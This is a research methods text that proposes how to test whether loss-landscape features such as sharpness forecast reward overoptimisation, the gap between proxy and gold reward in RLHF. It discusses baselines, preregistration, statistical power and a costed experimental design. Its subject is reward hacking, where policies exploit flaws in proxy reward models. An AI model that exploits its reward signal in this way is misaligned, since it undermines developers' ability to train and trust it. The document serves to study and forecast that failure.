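A landscape feature has to improve on what a developer knows before training: the proxy's size, how many comparisons it learned from, and its loss and accuracy on held-out comparisons. Suppose the share of pairs that a proxy misranks has a correlation of 0.6 with the gap. Sharpness has a correlation of 0.5 with the gap and 0.8 with misranking. The correlation between sharpness and the gap, holding misranking fixed, is

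(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)) ≈ 0.04

Sharpness looks almost as informative as accuracy in this example but adds practically nothing to it.

Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, show how to introduce a new measure under this standard. Their measure, prunability, is the smallest share of a network's weights that one can keep without raising the training loss by more than 10%. They compared it with a strong measure from each established family, including flatness and speed of training, and used conditional mutual information to check whether it added information beyond theirs. Prunability was similar to the flatness measures but more predictive, and had little in common with the others.

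There are also stronger baselines for landscape features than accuracy, such as exponential tilting and the rule that Luo and colleagues derived for predicting which outcomes will become more common. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) combines policies already trained on other rewards to approximate the policy that training on a new reward would produce, so a researcher could sample from that approximation and score the results. All of these forecasts avoid training a policy on the new proxy, but they need gold labels or other trained policies to predict gold reward.

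Two baselines therefore make sense. The first uses only size, data, validation loss and validation accuracy, and the feature has to beat it. The second is tilting, which uses gold labels. The feature doesn't have to beat tilting, but coming close without any labels would be valuable.

### Predictions made before the runs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a full test of a forecast in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, although their predictor isn't a landscape feature. They took six 1.7-billion-parameter policies that had already been trained against a proxy, and continued training each one against edited versions of that proxy. Eight edits raised or lowered the scores for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They also trained a ninth reward model as a placebo, using the same examples but with labels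 that reproduced the original proxy's scores. Comparing an edit with the placebo removes the effect of retraining. Six policies and nine reward models gave 54 runs.

One analysis used 16 sampled responses to each of 200 prompts to predict how an edit would change the proxy–gold gap. Within each prompt, it computed the covariance between the responses' gaps and the changes in reward caused by the edit. A positive covariance means that the edit rewards responses the proxy already overrates, so the gap should grow.

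Wang and colleagues recorded these forecasts before the runs, and also a rule for excluding edits that made too many responses reach the length limit. The rule excluded two of the eight edits. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of the other six closely matched their effect on the gap, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. The ranking also reversed under GRPO, from 0.89 to −0.83, and again when they gave all the reward models the same initial spread of scores, so differences in reward variance don't explain the reversal. Three ordinary upgrades of the reward model kept their predicted order throughout.

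A forecast of overoptimisation has to specify the amount of optimisation it applies to. A researcher who stopped at step 30 would have judged this forecast successful and recommended some of the wrong edits. The same could happen with a landscape feature measured at θ₀.

Wang and colleagues also give a good example of why predictions have to be made before seeing the results. They noticed in their results that the gap rose most late in training for the policies with the most additional KL divergence. They then made this a formal prediction, with numerical thresholds, for a new set of runs. In all nine comparisons, policies again moved further after edits that lowered a score than after edits that raised it. But gold reward did not fall with the distance moved, contrary to their prediction.

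Fixing the coefficients in advance also matters. A related test forecast how much the three upgrades would change formatting and response length. The forecast explained 66% of the change with coefficients frozen from the earlier runs, and 77% with coefficients refitted to the new runs. The 66% figure is the relevant one for a developer, who can't refit a forecast to a run that hasn't happened.

The researcher should test a landscape feature on cases that differ in kind from those used to fit the equation. Randomly setting aside a fifth of the proxies isn't enough, because a proxy with 20% of its labels flipped is nearly a duplicate of one with 22%. The researcher should leave out one whole type of corruption, fit the equation to the others, predict the gaps for the omitted type, and repeat this for each type. They should do the same with gold models and optimisers. Deng and colleagues followed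 this principle when they predicted hacking in training recipes that their simulator had not seen.

### Why 90 pairs from ten models are not 90 observations

Across the 90 gold–proxy pairs that Wen and colleagues formed from ten reward models, accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.752 with the normalised drop ratio for best-of-n. If the 90 pairs were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.65 to 0.83. But the pairs share reward models, so one unusual model affects 18 of them, nine as the proxy and nine as the gold reward. Ten independent observations would give an interval of 0.23 to 0.94, and the real uncertainty lies between these two cases.

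The problem is worse for a landscape feature. Accuracy depends on both members of a pair, although swapping their roles doesn't change it, so 90 pairs have only 45 different accuracies. Reward variance and sharpness depend on the proxy and the policy but not on the gold reward, so a study of either feature with this design would have only ten values, each repeated nine times.

The analysis can account for this by resampling models instead of pairs. The researcher draws ten models at random with replacement, keeping each model's prompts, checkpoints and repeated runs with it, then recomputes the correlation from the pairs those models form. Repeating this several thousand times gives an interval. For a significance test, the researcher can shuffle the ten feature values among the ten models and count how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one.

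### How many proxies a test needs

Razin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.834 between reward variance and the early gain in gold reward, but this figure is much less certain than it looks. They list seven sources of reward, including the gold reward itself, but the Spearman correlations they report fit only six. With six items and no ties, a Spearman correlation always equals 1 − k/35 for some whole number k. Their values of 0.714 and 0.200 are 1 − 10/35 and 1 − 28/35, and no ranking of seven items without ties gives 0.200.

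The standard way to get an interval for a correlation r from n observations is Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ · log((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.834 and n = 6, z is 1.20, with a standard error of 0.58. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.07 to 2.33, which corresponds to correlations from about 0.07 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no relationship to an almost perfect one. The ranks are no more conclusive, because a Spearman correlation of 0.714 or more would occur about 7% of the time with six proxies even if variance and gold gain were unrelated.

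The same formula gives the number of proxies a new study needs. The table uses the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. The last column shows how often a feature with that correlation would identify the better of two proxies, if both quantities are normally distributed.

| True correlation | Independent proxies needed | Better of two proxies identified |
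|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 80% |

Twenty proxies are enough to detect a feature that would be very useful for choosing between reward models, but too few to rule a feature out. Even if the observed correlation were zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.44 to 0.44.

These numbers are also underestimates, because each control variable in the regression adds about one proxy to the requirement and measurement noise adds many more. If repeat measurements of the feature correlate at 0.8, and repeat measurements of the gap do too, a true correlation of 0.3 appears as 0.24, and the study needs about 134 proxies instead of 85.

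### A complete design

The experiment proposed below combines these requirements. It mainly tests whether sharpness in the policy's weights, measured at θ₀, forecasts the proxy–gold gap at a fixed KL budget. Reward variance and the gradient norm, corrected for noise, are secondary features.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Initial policy | One instruction-following model with 1.7 billion parameters |
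| Proxy sizes | 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, from the policy's model family |
| Gold rewards | Two 8-billion-parameter reward models with different base models and preference data |
| Corruptions | Random label flips, fewer comparisons, a length bonus, a pseudo-random bonus |
| Doses | Six for each corruption, starting at zero |
| Total | 2 sizes × 2 gold rewards × 4 corruptions × 6 doses = 96 proxies |

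Gold model A labels the comparisons for half the proxies, and gold model B labels those for the other half. Both gold models score every trained policy. Each proxy has its own random seed and random sample of comparisons, so that errors vary between proxies with similar recipes. Most proxies learn from 20,000 comparisons, and only the series with fewer comparisons goes lower, down to 3,000.

The two bonuses are meant to separate smooth errors from erratic ones. The sixteen proxies with a dose of zero have no deliberate corruption and differ only in size, gold labels, seed and sample of comparisons. Comparing them shows whether sharpness can distinguish proxies that a developer made in the same way.

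The held-out comparisons should contain the same share of flipped labels as the training data, because a developer with noisy labels has no clean ones to test on. With 20% of labels flipped, a proxy that ranks 80% of pairs correctly will appear to be only 68% accurate. Giving the baseline clean labels would make it unrealistically strong.

Each proxy then goes through two kinds of optimisation. For best-of-n, the researcher draws one pool of 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and ranks it with every proxy. For reinforcement learning, they train the policy for 600 steps with RLOO, holding constant all settings that could act as confounds. They use a pilot study with separate proxies to set the KL budget at a level that every run should reach.

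This gives 96 main runs. Another 24 runs repeat a random quarter of them with new seeds to measure how reliable the outcome is, and 24 more repeat the same quarter with GRPO. Two runs optimise the gold rewards directly, which the normalised drop ratio requires. If one run per proxy has a reliability of 0.8, repeating every run would raise it only to 0.89, and the same computation could instead test twice as many proxies.

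As a negative control, the researcher uses a rank-preserving transformation to make a flatter and a steeper copy of each of twelve proxies. This adds 24 training runs, for a total of 170. All three versions of a proxy have the same best-of-n gold curve. If sharpness predicts the best-of-n gold reward of ordinary proxies, the fitted equation will wrongly predict different results for the copies, which would show that sharpness was predictive only because it correlated with ranking errors. This check has to use gold reward as the outcome rather than the gap, because the transformation changes the proxy's scores. In reinforcement learning, comparing the copies shows whether the shape of the scores has an effect of its own. The copies don't count as extra proxies in the regression.

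### The regression and its tests

The main equation is

gap_i = a + b · sharpness_i + c₁ · loss_i + c₂ · accuracy_i + c₃ · log(comparisons_i) + c₄ · size_i + error_i

The gap is measured at the KL budget, using the gold model that labelled the proxy's training data. Loss and accuracy come from the held-out comparisons. The equation omits the dose and type of corruption because a developer wouldn't know them.

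The researcher fits this equation, with and without sharpness, to the 48 proxies labelled by gold model A, then uses both versions without refitting to predict the gaps of the 48 proxies labelled by gold model B. The result is the percentage by which including sharpness reduces the average squared prediction error. The researcher also leaves out each corruption in turn, and applies the equation fitted to RLOO runs to the GRPO runs.

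With four controls, detecting a correlation of 0.3 between sharpness and the part of the gap that the controls don't explain takes about 89 independent proxies. The 96 proxies are not fully independent, because those with the same corruption resemble each other. If they provide only as much information as 60 independent proxies, the smallest correlation the study can detect is about 0.37.

Success needs a definition before the first run. A reasonable one has three parts:

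- Sharpness reduces the squared error on gold model B's proxies by at least 10%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 after the controls.
- The coefficient b is positive over all 96 proxies, with a 95% interval that excludes zero.
- No corruption type, proxy size or optimiser gives a clearly negative relationship, meaning an interval entirely below zero.

The last condition considers the worst case while allowing for chance variation. Splitting the proxies by corruption and size gives eight groups of twelve. Even if the true correlation were 0.5 in every group, at least one group would show a negative correlation about a third of the time.

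Other patterns of results would count against sharpness as a general forecast, or narrow the claim:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Sharpness predicts the gap at equal steps but not at equal KL | It measures how fast the policy moves |
| It correlates with the gap but doesn't improve on the baseline | Validation loss and accuracy already contain the information |
| It works for the pseudo-random bonus but not the length bonus | It detects erratic errors and misses smooth ones |
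| It works with only one gold model | It may detect that model's peculiarities |
| It works early in training and then reverses | It describes the start of training, as with the edits tested by Wang and colleagues |
| The correlation after controls is close to zero | Correlations above roughly 0.2 to 0.26 are unlikely |

Sharpness is most likely to fail on the length bonus, which is also the most realistic of the four corruptions, so a failure there would matter more than a failure on random flips.

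### What costs most

Policy training accounts for nearly all of the compute. Wang and colleagues used about 770 A100 GPU-hours for their 54 runs, or about 14 GPU-hours per 200-step run, with a policy of the same size as the one proposed here. At that rate, a 600-step run would take about 43 GPU-hours. The other figures in this table are rough estimates based on model sizes and the number of responses.

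| Part | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| 170 policy-training runs | 7,300 |
| Best-of-n pool, including about 100 million proxy scores | 400 |
| Scoring saved policy responses with both gold models | 200 |
| Training 96 reward models | 100 |
| Measuring landscape features | 100 |

Training the policies takes about 90% of the total 8,100 GPU-hours. Failed and discarded runs would add to this. Wang and colleagues' whole project used about 17% more computation than their reported runs, and the same overhead here would bring the total to around 9,500 GPU-hours.

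Proxies take little compute to train and measure, so a researcher can train more than 96, discard any that fail the checks on accuracy and shape, and select from the rest a set in which sharpness and accuracy vary as independently as possible. This makes each policy run, which takes much more compute, more informative. The researcher must select the set before anyone trains a policy or sees a best-of-n gold curve.

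The researcher can also run the experiment in two stages. The first stage, the 48 main runs for gold model A, would take about 2,100 GPU-hours. If sharpness shows no relationship with the gap in these runs, the interval would be roughly −0.3 to 0.3, and the researcher could stop the study under a rule written in advance. If there is a relationship, the second stage tests it on proxies and a gold model that were not used in the first stage.
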